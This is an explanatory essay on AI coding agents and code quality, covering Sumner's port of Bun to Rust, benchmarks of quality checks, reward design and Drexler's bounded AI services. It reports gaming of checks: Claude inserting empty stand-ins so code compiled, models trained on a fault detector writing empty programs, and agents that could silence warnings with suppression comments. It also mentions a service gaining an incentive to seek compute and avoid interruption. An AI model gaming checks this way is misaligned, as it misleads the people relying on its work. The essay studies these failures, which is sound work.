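Pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality when a growing share of the work reaches the product without a person reading it. The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after merging. But people mostly revert changes that visibly break something, so a limit repeated in four files would never show up in it. He and colleagues say their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. Their result is compatible with METR's because maintainers may object to half of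 the passing patches while a company that merges similar ones sees no immediate harm.

### A million lines and one test suite

The largest recent example of an AI task that ended at a functional check is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust with up to 64 instances of Claude working in parallel. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he is reporting on his employer's model.

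He ported Bun to Rust to improve a non-functional quality. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because programmers had to free each piece of memory by hand, exactly once, and sometimes made mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so catching those no longer depends on careful reviewers.

The port took 11 days and added about a million lines. It was to be considered complete when Bun's whole test suite, which has more than 57,000 tests on each of three listed platforms, passed on every platform. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself, and merged the port after a build passed on all six platforms. He writes that he was confident enough to merge it but not yet to release it.

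Earlier, when the intermediate goal was to make all parts of the program compile, Claude replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewing instances, which looked for faults in every change, to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within hours.

Some qualities were part of the completion condition from the start, because the suite already included many tests for memory leaks. Other checks came after the merge or concern the version that resulted from it:

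| Quality | How Sumner's team checked it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 11 rounds of review with Anthropic's security tool; continuous testing of parsers with generated inputs | The team addressed the findings; the parser tests led to around 15 proposed fixes |
| Memory use | 2,000 builds of a project in one process | 609 MB, down from 6,745 MB |
| Speed | Five web-server setups and three development tasks | 2–5% faster |
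| Maintainability | Reading old and new code side by side | The new code "feels very similar" to the old |

Eight weeks after the merge, Sumner still listed refactoring to do. The port had passed every test but introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, Claude had translated a Zig check into a Rust construct that looks the same but is left out of the released version. The check also performed a necessary step, so a feature worked in the developers' builds but broke for users.

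Millions of people were soon using the port. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since June 2026. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his copy of Claude Code contained the new version, which Bun had then published only as a preview.

The evidence on maintainability is the thinnest. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand a mechanical translation of it. This is plausible for his own team, but he doesn't report how long it takes to change the new code. The port was also an unusually favourable task, because the old program specified what the new one had to do in almost every case and the team had spent years building the tests. An agent asked to add a feature usually has no such specification or tests.

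## Adding quality checks to the AI task

In most of the experiments described so far, functional tests were the only check that counted towards finishing the task. If models neglect other qualities because people leave them out of the task, adding them should end the neglect. Extra instructions about these qualities made the code cleaner in SlopCodeBench and slightly more often secure in SusVibes, but mostly reduced the number of working solutions. Instructions are only the simplest method, and several others check the code the model has written.

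### Six methods

Suppose the online shop wants an AI system to write a secure and maintainable password reset. The shop adds a quality instruction to its request, which is a sentence asking for these qualities, and the model answers as usual.

An analyzer loop adds a check on the result:

1. The model writes the code.
2. A static analyzer lists its warnings, for example about an unused variable or a database query that an attacker could manipulate.
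3. The model receives the warnings and revises the code.
4. The loop keeps the revision if the available tests still pass and there are fewer warnings than before.
5. These steps repeat until no warnings remain or the budget runs out.

In self-review, the model criticises its own code and then revises it. A second model can write the criticism instead. This can be another copy of the same model, which works from a list of criteria and hasn't seen the conversation in which the first copy wrote the code.

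In best-of-n, the model writes n separate solutions and revises none of them. A program discards those that fail the example tests in the request, then picks the remaining solution with the fewest or least serious analyzer warnings.

Training with a quality reward happens before the shop sends its request. The model's developer uses reinforcement learning, as it would with tests alone, but also runs an analyzer on every attempt and bases the reward partly on the results.

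### What published studies leave out

Kadam's review extracted 737 results from 628 studies of these methods, and in 561 of those results the method improved the quality it targeted. Only 70 of the studies measured any other quality, so a team reading about a method for making code more secure can rarely find out whether it also makes the code harder to change. Correctness was reported more often, but 161 of the 561 successful results don't include it, and in another 143 it was unchanged, mixed or worse.

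Another problem is that a study may compare a loop that calls the model ten times with a single attempt, so some of the improvement could come from the nine extra calls. Kadam therefore reran ten techniques with the same number of calls each.

The work is a preprint by a single author, who used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the studies and extract their results, and then reviewed its decisions. A colleague who independently recoded a sample disagreed with about 21% of the recorded directions of effect, so the counts above are approximate. The new experiments don't depend on those counts, but Claude Opus 5.5 was both one of the models in the experiments and a judge of maintainability. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave broadly similar results.

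### Ten techniques with equal budgets

The main experiment used four models: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. The ten techniques were the six methods above, planning before coding, looking up examples of good code, and two further kinds of training. Each technique had 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task, including any calls to a reviewer. Most tasks required only a short piece of code.

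Kadam trained only the two Gemma models, so the larger one gives the fullest comparison. Every method in the table except the single attempt had up to four calls. For both the quality instruction and the trained model, these calls also went to writing four solutions and picking the best.

| Method | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Maintainability score from an AI judge (1–5) | Correct and secure (CWEval) | Correct on HumanEval+ | Correct on new contests |
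|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 49.5% | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Quality instruction | 24.7 | 4.03 | 58.9% | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 3.94 | 56.3% | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Self-review | 24.6 | 4.21 | 48.0% | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Second model as reviewer | 23.1 | 4.16 | 48.7% | 92.3% | 28.8% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 55.4% | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Training with a quality reward | 12.9 | 4.51 | 56.2% | 88.3% | 28.1% |

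CWEval is a set of 119 tasks with tests for both function and security. With so few tasks, a difference of less than about seven points in that column could be due to chance.

To keep the comparison fair, Kadam first looks at four measures that neither the analyzer loop nor best-of-n tries to improve: code complexity, the judge's score, and two security benchmarks that use tests or attacks. Best-of-four matched or beat each of the six other training-free methods in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, though "matched" often means only that the difference was within the margin of error. People who rated a sample of the code found no clear difference between best-of-four and any other technique. Much of these methods' gain over a single attempt therefore seems to come from the extra calls, and a team can get about as much by asking four times and choosing the best answer.

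### Asking for quality

With only one call, the quality instruction raised the analyzer's count of maintainability warnings on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. The solutions were also 9–14% longer, so each contained more warnings in total. The lower figure in the table comes from choosing among four solutions.

Kadam measured only the effect of adding a general instruction, because the maintainability benchmarks already name the desired quality in each request, for example by limiting the length of functions. SlopCodeBench's prompt listed particular bad habits and worked much better on that benchmark's own measures. A model can act on "avoid huge functions" more easily than on "write maintainable code", but the list has to include the habits that matter.

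Sun and colleagues tried more specific requests on real projects. They ran the same agent framework with three models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from open-source Python repositories. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 36% of the problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner 20% and GPT-4o 16%. For the 17 problems that all three solved, the researchers asked each model to write its patch again with one quality in mind: maintainability, security, running time or memory use.

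The new request included the model's earlier, working patch. For maintainability and security, it also included the warnings from the static analyzer CodeQL and the lines they referred to. The table shows how many of the new patches still solved the problem.

| Model | Maintainability warnings: fewer / same / more | Security warnings: fewer / same / more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 / 4 / 0 | Only two patches still worked |
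| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 / 12 / 1 | 1 / 11 / 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 / 13 / 2 | 1 / 12 / 1 |

Most security counts were zero from the start and couldn't fall. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude 4 Sonnet each improved maintainability on only one problem, the same one from a library called xarray, where the number of warnings fell by about half. It fell by the same amount when the request was about running time or memory, so the maintainability request probably wasn't the cause. Sun and colleagues call it "negative optimization" when the result gets worse instead. In the worst case, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to reduce three maintainability warnings, and its new patch had 44.

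All three models also started with working patches and ended with fewer. GPT-4o's success rate under the security prompt was the lowest, at 2 of 17. Many new patches failed because they didn't fit the existing files, which is a formatting problem more than a conflict between security and function. The models also had only one try each in this round.

Running time appears to have improved more. All ten of GPT-4o's working patches ran the tests faster after a request for speed, but its patches sped up about as much after a request for maintainability. On one Django problem, the time fell from 38.8 seconds to 14.1 with the speed prompt and 14.0 with the maintainability prompt. Conditions on the test machine may have changed between the two rounds, so these gains are weak evidence that asking for speed works.

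The models' original patches triggered more than 400 maintainability recommendations per model, compared with 30 for the human patches, but over 90% of each model's total came from its xarray patch. On most of the other problems, a patch triggered two recommendations.

### Fewer warnings, but not much better code

The analyzer loop clearly beat best-of-n on the analyzer's own warning counts. With each of the four models, it cut maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines by 61% to 64% compared with a single attempt. Security warnings fell by a similar proportion.

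The other measures moved much less. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share of programs with at least one security warning fell from 43% to 14%. On CWEval, which tests whether code is actually secure as well as correct, the same model's score rose only from 75% to 80%, a difference within the margin of error. The AI judge rated the loop's code below best-of-four code on all four models, but above code from a single attempt on three of them.

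Analyzer warnings were a reasonable measure to begin with. Across 440 programs that Kadam rated by hand, those with fewer warnings generally got higher ratings (a correlation of −0.81). But that correlation covers code from all the techniques together. Careful programmers tend to leave few unused variables, but a model that deletes unused variables hasn't necessarily been careful about anything else.

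Training produced the same pattern. The model trained with a quality reward produced about a third fewer warnings than best-of-four, but its HumanEval+ solve rate was about six percentage points lower. Differences between the two on the judge's score, CWEval and the new contests were within the margin of error.

### Lost correctness on an old benchmark

HumanEval+ has 164 short programming problems, first published in 2021 and later given many more tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and the larger Gemma model each solved about 96% in a single attempt, and almost every technique lowered that score. The analyzer loop lowered the Gemma model's score by ten points, even though it rejected any revision that failed the example tests. Every method that involved no training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, which started at 81%.

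Kadam also used problems from programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which none of the models can have seen in training. On these problems, no technique made a significant difference to correctness for any of the four models. One possible explanation for the losses on HumanEval+ is that the stronger models had memorised answers to it, so revising an answer mostly made it worse. Another is that a model that scores 96% has far more correct answers to break than wrong ones to fix. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it used too few contests to detect a loss of less than about six points.

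However, one model did worse on some new tasks. DeepSWE, released in July 2026, has 113 larger tasks in real repositories. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75% of them in a single run but 66–68% with planning, the analyzer loop, self-review or retrieved examples. The other three models showed no significant change. A team that adds a quality check should therefore test whether the new process still solves the team's own problems, whatever the published benchmarks show.

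### One success in 66

Ten techniques might not include the best ones, so Kadam also used the larger Gemma model to compare 66 techniques from the literature. These were the most cited techniques and recent ones with large reported gains. By average score, 51 did better than a single attempt. On the main measure of the quality they targeted, only one was clearly better than best-of-n, 22 were clearly worse, and 43 showed no clear difference.

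Out of 66 comparisons, about two would show a clear improvement by chance alone, so the one success, a method called CodeChain, may be due to chance. All the results come from one mid-sized model and short tasks, so some of the techniques may do better with stronger models or in large repositories.

Results also depended on how Kadam measured a quality. Of the 29 techniques aimed at security, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only six produced more code that was both correct and secure. All 22 techniques aimed at speed beat a single attempt on measured running time, but only nine beat it on a score based on the number of processor instructions, which is a steadier measure.

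### How a quality check becomes the goal

This pattern occurs because a task that ends when no warnings remain gives the model as little reason to work on anything else as one that ends when the tests pass. Suppose an analyzer flags unexplained numbers in the code for the password reset. The model can replace the 30-minute limit with a separate named constant in each of the four files. The warnings disappear, but a programmer who wants to change the limit still has to find all four constants.

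In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for security and maintainability faults and used its output as a reward in training. When this was the only reward, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, since these have no faults to detect.

The researchers then added functional tests to the reward:

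r = α × q + (1 − α) × f

Here q is 1 if the detector finds no fault and 0 otherwise, f is the share of tests that the program passes, and α sets the weight of each. A program that doesn't run gets −1. The following examples use equal weights:

| Program | q | f | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests, no fault detected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes all tests, one fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Runs but does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
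| Passes three of five tests, one fault | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

By this arithmetic, a program that does nothing gets the same reward as a working program with a single fault, and a higher reward than one that only partly works. The highest reward still goes to a program that works and has no detected faults, and Yao and colleagues report that their method mostly outperformed earlier ones. Kadam rewarded only solutions that passed the tests and had no warnings, so a program that does nothing would get zero. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends basing rewards on running the code and, where possible, making rewards for secondary goals depend on correctness. The drawback of Kadam's method is that if no attempt at a task meets both conditions, all attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from them.

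A better formula doesn't make the detector more complete. For maintainability, Yao and colleagues used MyPy, a tool that looks for missing or inconsistent data types in Python code. MyPy would accept four copies of the 30-minute limit as long as each had the right type. The researchers evaluated the trained models with the same detectors, so their results can't show whether the code improved in ways the detectors miss.

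A check can also approve bad changes when the model isn't trying to trick it. Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023), in *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, had GPT-3.5 revise files that CodeQL had flagged, and discarded revisions that still triggered the warning. According to Kadam, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that CodeQL had passed. CodeQL checked only whether the original problem was gone, so it could pass a revision that repaired the faulty function but also altered a correct one.

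An agent can even remove a warning without changing what the program does. SonarQube, another analyzer, ignores any line that carries a certain comment. Programmers need this feature because analyzers raise false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that can use the feature only after a separate step has judged the warning to be false. An agent without that step, whose task ends when no warnings remain, could put the comment on every line.

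Best-of-n puts less pressure on the measure, since the model never sees the warnings, but it can still favour the wrong solutions. A simple statistical model shows how. If the analyzer's score and some quality both follow a bell curve across solutions, the expected change in that quality from picking the best score is:

change = ρ × m(n)

The change is in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the score and the quality. m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. If ρ is 0.5, choosing from sixteen solutions improves the quality by about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for four solutions. If another quality has a correlation of −0.2 with the score, the same choice worsens it by 0.2 standard deviations with four solutions and 0.35 with sixteen.

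Favoring programs with fewer warnings could reduce correctness, since a program that doesn't handle an unusual case is shorter and has fewer places for a warning. Kadam found that on both Gemma models, best-of-n left fewer warnings as n grew but also solved fewer HumanEval+ problems.

### Do stronger models need the checks?

Quality checks would matter less if more capable models wrote better code without them. Kadam compared single attempts by thirteen models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3. Models that solved more contest problems also tended to write more maintainable and more secure code. Contest results correlated at −0.96 with maintainability warnings and at 0.97 with scores on BaxBench, which tests security by attacking web applications. Three of the models were much weaker than the rest, which makes high correlations easier to obtain.

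The efficiency of the code hardly rose with the capability of the model, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.15 on two benchmarks of short programs. Stronger models did do better on GSO and SWE-fficiency, where the task is to make a program faster. Models have apparently become better at optimising code but don't write faster code unless asked.

Security has improved but still lags far behind functionality. On SusVibes, each of the ten strongest models had a functional pass rate 38 to 44 percentage points higher than its security pass rate. These models wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten of the benchmark's tasks. The rate for ordinary software may be lower, but newer models don't yet remove the need for security tests.

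### Several measures and a human reader

A team can make a misleading result less likely by combining measures with different weaknesses. A program that does nothing has no warnings but fails the functional tests. A program whose warnings are silenced with comments may pass those tests but fail a simulated attack, and a reviewer who reads the code will notice the comments.

Some evidence suggests that such combinations help. Kadam cites a loop by Blyth and colleagues that accepted a revision only if it passed the tests and didn't increase a weighted count of warnings. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with security warnings fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that worked rose from 37% to 47%. In the CodeQL experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the revisions by criteria like those a developer would use. This removed about a quarter of the false positives, leaving the rest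 for human reviewers.

If the agent receives every measure as feedback, though, together they become its completion condition. So the team needs at least one measure that the agent never sees and that doesn't decide when the task ends. Kadam recommends this independence for research, and recommends that companies decide whether to release code based on security tests or attacks instead of warning counts.

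Human review is the most flexible of these measures, because a reader can object to something that nobody thought to put in a rule. It is also the slowest, and readers disagree. Kadam's two main raters agreed only moderately about the same programs. A team that can't read everything could read a random sample of the patches that passed every automated check, since the checks missed any faults that remain in them.

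## What this means for AI services built from bounded tasks

When a team adds quality checks to an AI task, people outside the task still decide what to check and when to check again. Eric Drexler's proposal for advanced AI would build almost everything from bounded tasks, including much of this decision-making, so the proposal depends heavily on whether those tasks can have clear ends.

### Many services instead of one agent

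*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how a large collection of AI services could do any kind of intellectual work without people building a single machine that pursues its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services* page defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the service takes in text, returns the translated text, and is then finished. The collection as a whole can do anything because some of its services develop new ones.

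Tasks are bounded for safety. If a system's objective is "bounded in space, time, and scope", distant consequences don't count towards it, so acquiring money or power doesn't help achieve it. Developers can also penalise the system's use of resources in training. Drexler argues that strong optimisation then removes whatever doesn't serve the task, leaving components no spare time to consider unrelated goals such as world domination.

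He expects work on a service to continue after it passes its tests. In his account, development runs from defining a function through design, testing and deployment to "in-use feedback, and ongoing upgrades". He also lists services for security, criticism and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Most of the coding agents in the experiments above worked without this kind of support.

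### Does a clear end lead to neglected qualities?

The experiments with coding agents still raise a worry about this design:

1. A bounded task ends when its completion condition holds.
2. The conditions that people can check at delivery are mostly functional.
3. So the task ends with the other qualities left undone.

This argument is this reference's own. Scott Alexander's review of the proposal, reposted as *Ten years ago, everyone was talking about superintelligence, the singularity* (2019), reports AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's related concern that AI services will satisfy objective criteria better than vague goals.

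Current agents don't stop as promptly as the argument assumes. They often continue for many steps after the first correct fix, although they mostly recheck it. Drexler's services would probably stop sooner, because the optimisation he relies on for safety would remove those extra steps. It would also remove half an hour spent moving the 30-minute limit for reset links into one file, unless the objective rewarded that tidying. He suggests that the objective should also penalise unintended effects that matter to people. This would cover a leak of customers' addresses, if the developers could detect it in training, but not four copies of a time limit, which have no such effect on the day of delivery.

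In common practice, checkable conditions are mostly functional, but more non-functional requirements could be made checkable. Teams could test about half of the "non-functional" requirements that Eckhardt and colleagues classified. However, rewriting a requirement can't make it cover attacks nobody has thought of or changes nobody has requested yet.

The conclusion also goes too far, because a worker can do something well even if nobody checks it. For example, developers had no detectable extra trouble extending AI-assisted code, although even the strongest models often wrote working but insecure code on SusVibes. A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that these qualities may be left undone and a passed check doesn't show whether they were. That is a serious problem for a design in which thousands of services rely on one another's results.

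Drexler's partial answer is that a service can focus on a task without a formal specification of it. Nobody has formally defined good translation, yet systems learn it from examples and from the scores they receive in training. A coding service could learn careful programming from maintainers' reviews in the same way. But a bilingual reader can judge a translated sentence as soon as it arrives, and nobody has to modify the sentence next year. Some of the most important evidence about a password reset feature arrives months after delivery, so training would have to wait for it or rely on a reviewer's forecast.

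### Neglect or no end

Writing the quality into the task, for example by asking for a password reset that is "as secure as possible", leaves the task with no end, because the service can always try another attack or replace another component. If each hour of searching finds a tenth of the remaining flaws, 12% are left after 20 hours and 1.5% after 40. A service that took the request literally would therefore have an incentive to get more computing time and avoid interruption, and bounding the task was supposed to remove such incentives. The service might also make the reset impossible to use, because that would be the most secure option.

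If people leave a quality out of the task, the service may neglect it, but if they ask for as much of it as possible, the task is no longer bounded.

*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes a milder version of the second problem, in which an agent removes every conceivable risk from a trivial task and ignores how much effort its own deliberation takes. The paper measures the wasted effort by comparing the effort the agent used with the minimum the task required. This works only if the task has a known minimum, and a requirement such as "as secure as possible" has no minimum.

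The middle course between the two is to ask for a result that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Somebody then has to make sure the work stops at that point, and there are at least four ways to do this. The figures in the examples below are invented.

### A threshold

The shop could add three conditions to the five tests for its password reset:

- Each link contains at least 128 random bits.
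- Over 10,000 requests of each kind, the average response times for registered and unregistered addresses differ by less than 1 millisecond.
- When a tester changes the time limit from 30 to 10 minutes in one setting, an 11-minute-old link does nothing and the email states the new limit.

A service can meet all three conditions and stop. The last one also turns a small part of maintainability into a functional check, because code that repeats the limit in several files would probably fail it.

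The drawback is that the thresholds don't cover everything. If response times vary with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds and the tester sends 10,000 requests of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 20 × √(2 / 10,000), or about 0.28 milliseconds. The tester can therefore reliably detect a difference of 1 millisecond. An attacker who sends a million requests of each kind reduces the error to 0.03 milliseconds and can detect a difference of 0.1 milliseconds, which would have passed the test. Limiting how many requests one visitor can make would help, but somebody has to think of it. The third condition also covers only one of the changes the shop may want.

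### A fixed budget of effort

The shop could instead pay a service to attack the reset for a set number of hours and repair whatever it finds, a task that always ends. The shop can sensibly set the budget by adding hours for as long as the next one is worth more than it costs.

Suppose the reset has five flaws, each of which would cost the shop $2,000 if it stayed. An hour of searching costs $50 and finds a tenth of the flaws that remain. After *h* hours, the next hour is expected to save:

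5 × 0.9^*h* × 0.1 × $2,000 = $1,000 × 0.9^*h*

This falls below $50 after 29 hours, when the expected number of remaining flaws is about 0.25. But if the service finds only 3% of the remaining flaws per hour, about two are left by then. The shop would see three repaired flaws instead of nearly five, and might take the lower number as good news. The task ends on time in both cases, but that doesn't show that the reset is secure.

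*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes judging an agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had. By that standard, the service may have worked correctly in both cases. This is a fair way to judge a worker, and it would help the shop decide whether to use the service again. But it doesn't help a customer whose account a thief took over through one of the two remaining flaws.

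### Review and repair, repeated

Drexler favours independent review and red-teaming by separate services. For the reset, one service could write the code, a second could have an hour to look for known types of attack, and a third could repair what the second found. The shop would then rerun its tests. Each task in this round has an end, and the shop could repeat the round whenever somebody changed the code or published a new kind of attack.

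The reviews add more when the reviewers differ. If three reviewers each have a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the reviewers are copies of one model and tend to miss the same flaws, the chance may stay near 60%. For this reason, Drexler recommends systems with different knowledge and roles.

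Even varied reviewers can't guarantee a complete search with a limited number of queries. *Raven* (2026), a paper on combining AI agents, considers targets hidden among N positions, where each query reveals one position. Fewer than N queries can't guarantee finding every target, whether one agent makes them all or a group divides them. If the reset has 2,000 combinations of inputs to test, neither ten reviewers with 100 queries each nor one reviewer with 1,000 can guarantee a complete search. Being able to read the code helps, because a reviewer may then rule out many combinations at once.

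Repairs can also introduce flaws. If one repair in five creates a new flaw, five original flaws lead to about six repairs in total, from 5 / (1 − 0.2), and then the repairs end. If each repair created one new flaw on average, the repairs would never end.

The main drawback of this approach is that although each round ends, nothing in it determines how many rounds to run. A rule such as "stop after two rounds without findings" is another threshold. There must also be a way to detect when to start again.

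### A standing monitoring service

A monitoring service could track how quickly reset emails arrive, how many links fail, which customers report stolen accounts, and whether anyone has published a vulnerability in a component. It could also record how long programmers take to change the reset feature, which is more direct evidence of maintainability than any measurement at delivery. But the service has to keep running for as long as the shop offers resets.

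Drexler includes monitoring and upgrading among tasks that are "bounded in scope and duration", and elsewhere calls for "ongoing monitoring of deployed systems". These statements are compatible if monitoring consists of many short tasks. Each night, a new run of the service could read the day's records, write a report and end. No single run would have to plan for the indefinite future, so his safety argument would still hold. But the shop would have an open-ended obligation to start a new run every night.

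Dividing the work this way can hide slow changes. If delivery times rise by 1% a week, they barely change from one night to the next, but after a year the emails take 68% longer to arrive. A run can detect this only if it has records from earlier runs. The more information the runs pass on, the more they resemble one long-running system, and Drexler lists controlling what a system retains as one way to constrain it. A table of weekly averages for a password reset is harmless, but a service that coordinates a whole company would need to store much more.

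Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, similarly thinks that an overseer that allocates work to other services would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, and that their real disagreement is over whether such a system could compete with a unified one.

Monitoring has an advantage at scale. Drexler calculates that if N copies of a system are in use and developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any one copy encounters a given error is at most 1/N. If a thousand shops use the same reset, one shop would run into the problem and the other 999 would receive the fix. This works for accidents that happen one at a time, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the shared code could use it against all thousand shops in one night.

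### Services that pass and a system that fails

In Drexler's model, complex services rely on narrower ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as a network in which one service's output can be another's input, while each service optimises only a short-term goal. Suppose separate services provide the parts of the password reset and each passes its own checks:

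| Part | What it does correctly | What goes wrong in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Creates links that nobody can guess | The mail service archives every message, so anyone who can read the archive has working links |
| Mail | Delivers 95% of messages within a minute and retries the rest for an hour | Some links arrive after they have expired |
| Web page | Shows the same page for every address | It waits for the link service only if the address is registered, so the response time reveals who has an account |
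| All three | Each defines the 30-minute limit in one place | The system as a whole defines it in three |

In the last row, every part would pass a check for repeated limits. Speed can fail the same way, as with the 100 search servers.

These failures come from assumptions built into one service about another, such as that mail is private or arrives promptly. The shop can write these assumptions down as requirements, for instance that the mail service must not archive messages with reset links. But someone who knows both services has to recognise the assumptions first.

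Drexler provides for tests of whole systems as well as components. He also warns that coupled services could develop unintended behaviour, though he is mainly concerned there with behaviour resembling that of a goal-seeking agent. He is more optimistic about coordination, and argues that the knowledge needed to manage a chemical plant, for example, has "only limited overlap" with the knowledge central to the separate tasks. That is plausible for schedules and budgets, but less so for security, where the danger may lie in an archive setting that neither service's developers thought important. Ngo objects more generally that many complex tasks don't divide easily, and that less powerful services are harder to combine into something competitive.

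### Who owns the qualities of the whole

A test of the complete reset is another bounded task, so somebody has to commission it, choose its thresholds and act on the result. That person also has to decide which quality to put first when two conflict, which risks to accept, and when the shop will stop supporting the feature. Someone still has to make these decisions after each service has finished its task. In a small shop, that might be the head of engineering. The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives manufacturers part of the responsibility for the products it covers.

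One solution is for an institution to keep the open-ended responsibility and give the services only bounded parts of the work. Companies, for example, already have obligations with no fixed end. This solution is this reference's own inference, but it fits Drexler's expectation that senior people will keep control of strategic decisions because handing them over would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits.

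The arrangement depends on people having enough time and knowledge to exercise that responsibility. A manager who approves thousands of a service's proposed thresholds is an owner in name only. Ngo expects companies to remove people from such roles for efficiency once those people can't improve on the AI's advice. If an AI service then became the owner, it would have to keep the system secure, fast, usable and maintainable indefinitely, which isn't a bounded task.

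### Are AI services any different from human teams?

The problem isn't specific to AI. Human teams also work to deadlines and stop when the tests pass, and companies already use thresholds, budgets, reviews and monitoring. How long the worker stays matters more. A programmer who expects to change the reset next spring has a reason to keep it tidy, and may remember why the mail archive matters. A contractor who leaves after delivery has less reason to care, and the next contractor won't remember what the first one knew. A bounded service is more like the contractor. Notes from earlier tasks could replace some of the lost memory, but they would also make the services less separate.

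Bounded tasks have still produced plenty of usable software. The port of Bun counted as complete when it passed a test suite, yet it soon had millions of users, and the team was still there to fix the regressions. The case supports using bounded tasks inside an organisation that keeps maintaining the product. Some short-lived software doesn't need maintenance. The shop can delete a page built for one weekend's sale before anyone has to change it.

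More capable models may also supply quality that nobody requested. In Kadam's comparison of thirteen models, the stronger ones generally wrote more secure and maintainable code. Drexler expects services to use models of human approval so that "standard useful features are included by default". Such a service might give the reset a constant response time and a single setting for the time limit without instruction. But if training penalises every unnecessary step, these additions will last only if developers also include quality in the training objective.

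Greater capability doesn't determine how much quality the shop should aim for either. A better model might estimate more accurately how many thefts another month of security work would prevent, but the shop would still have to decide whether preventing them was worth opening a month later.
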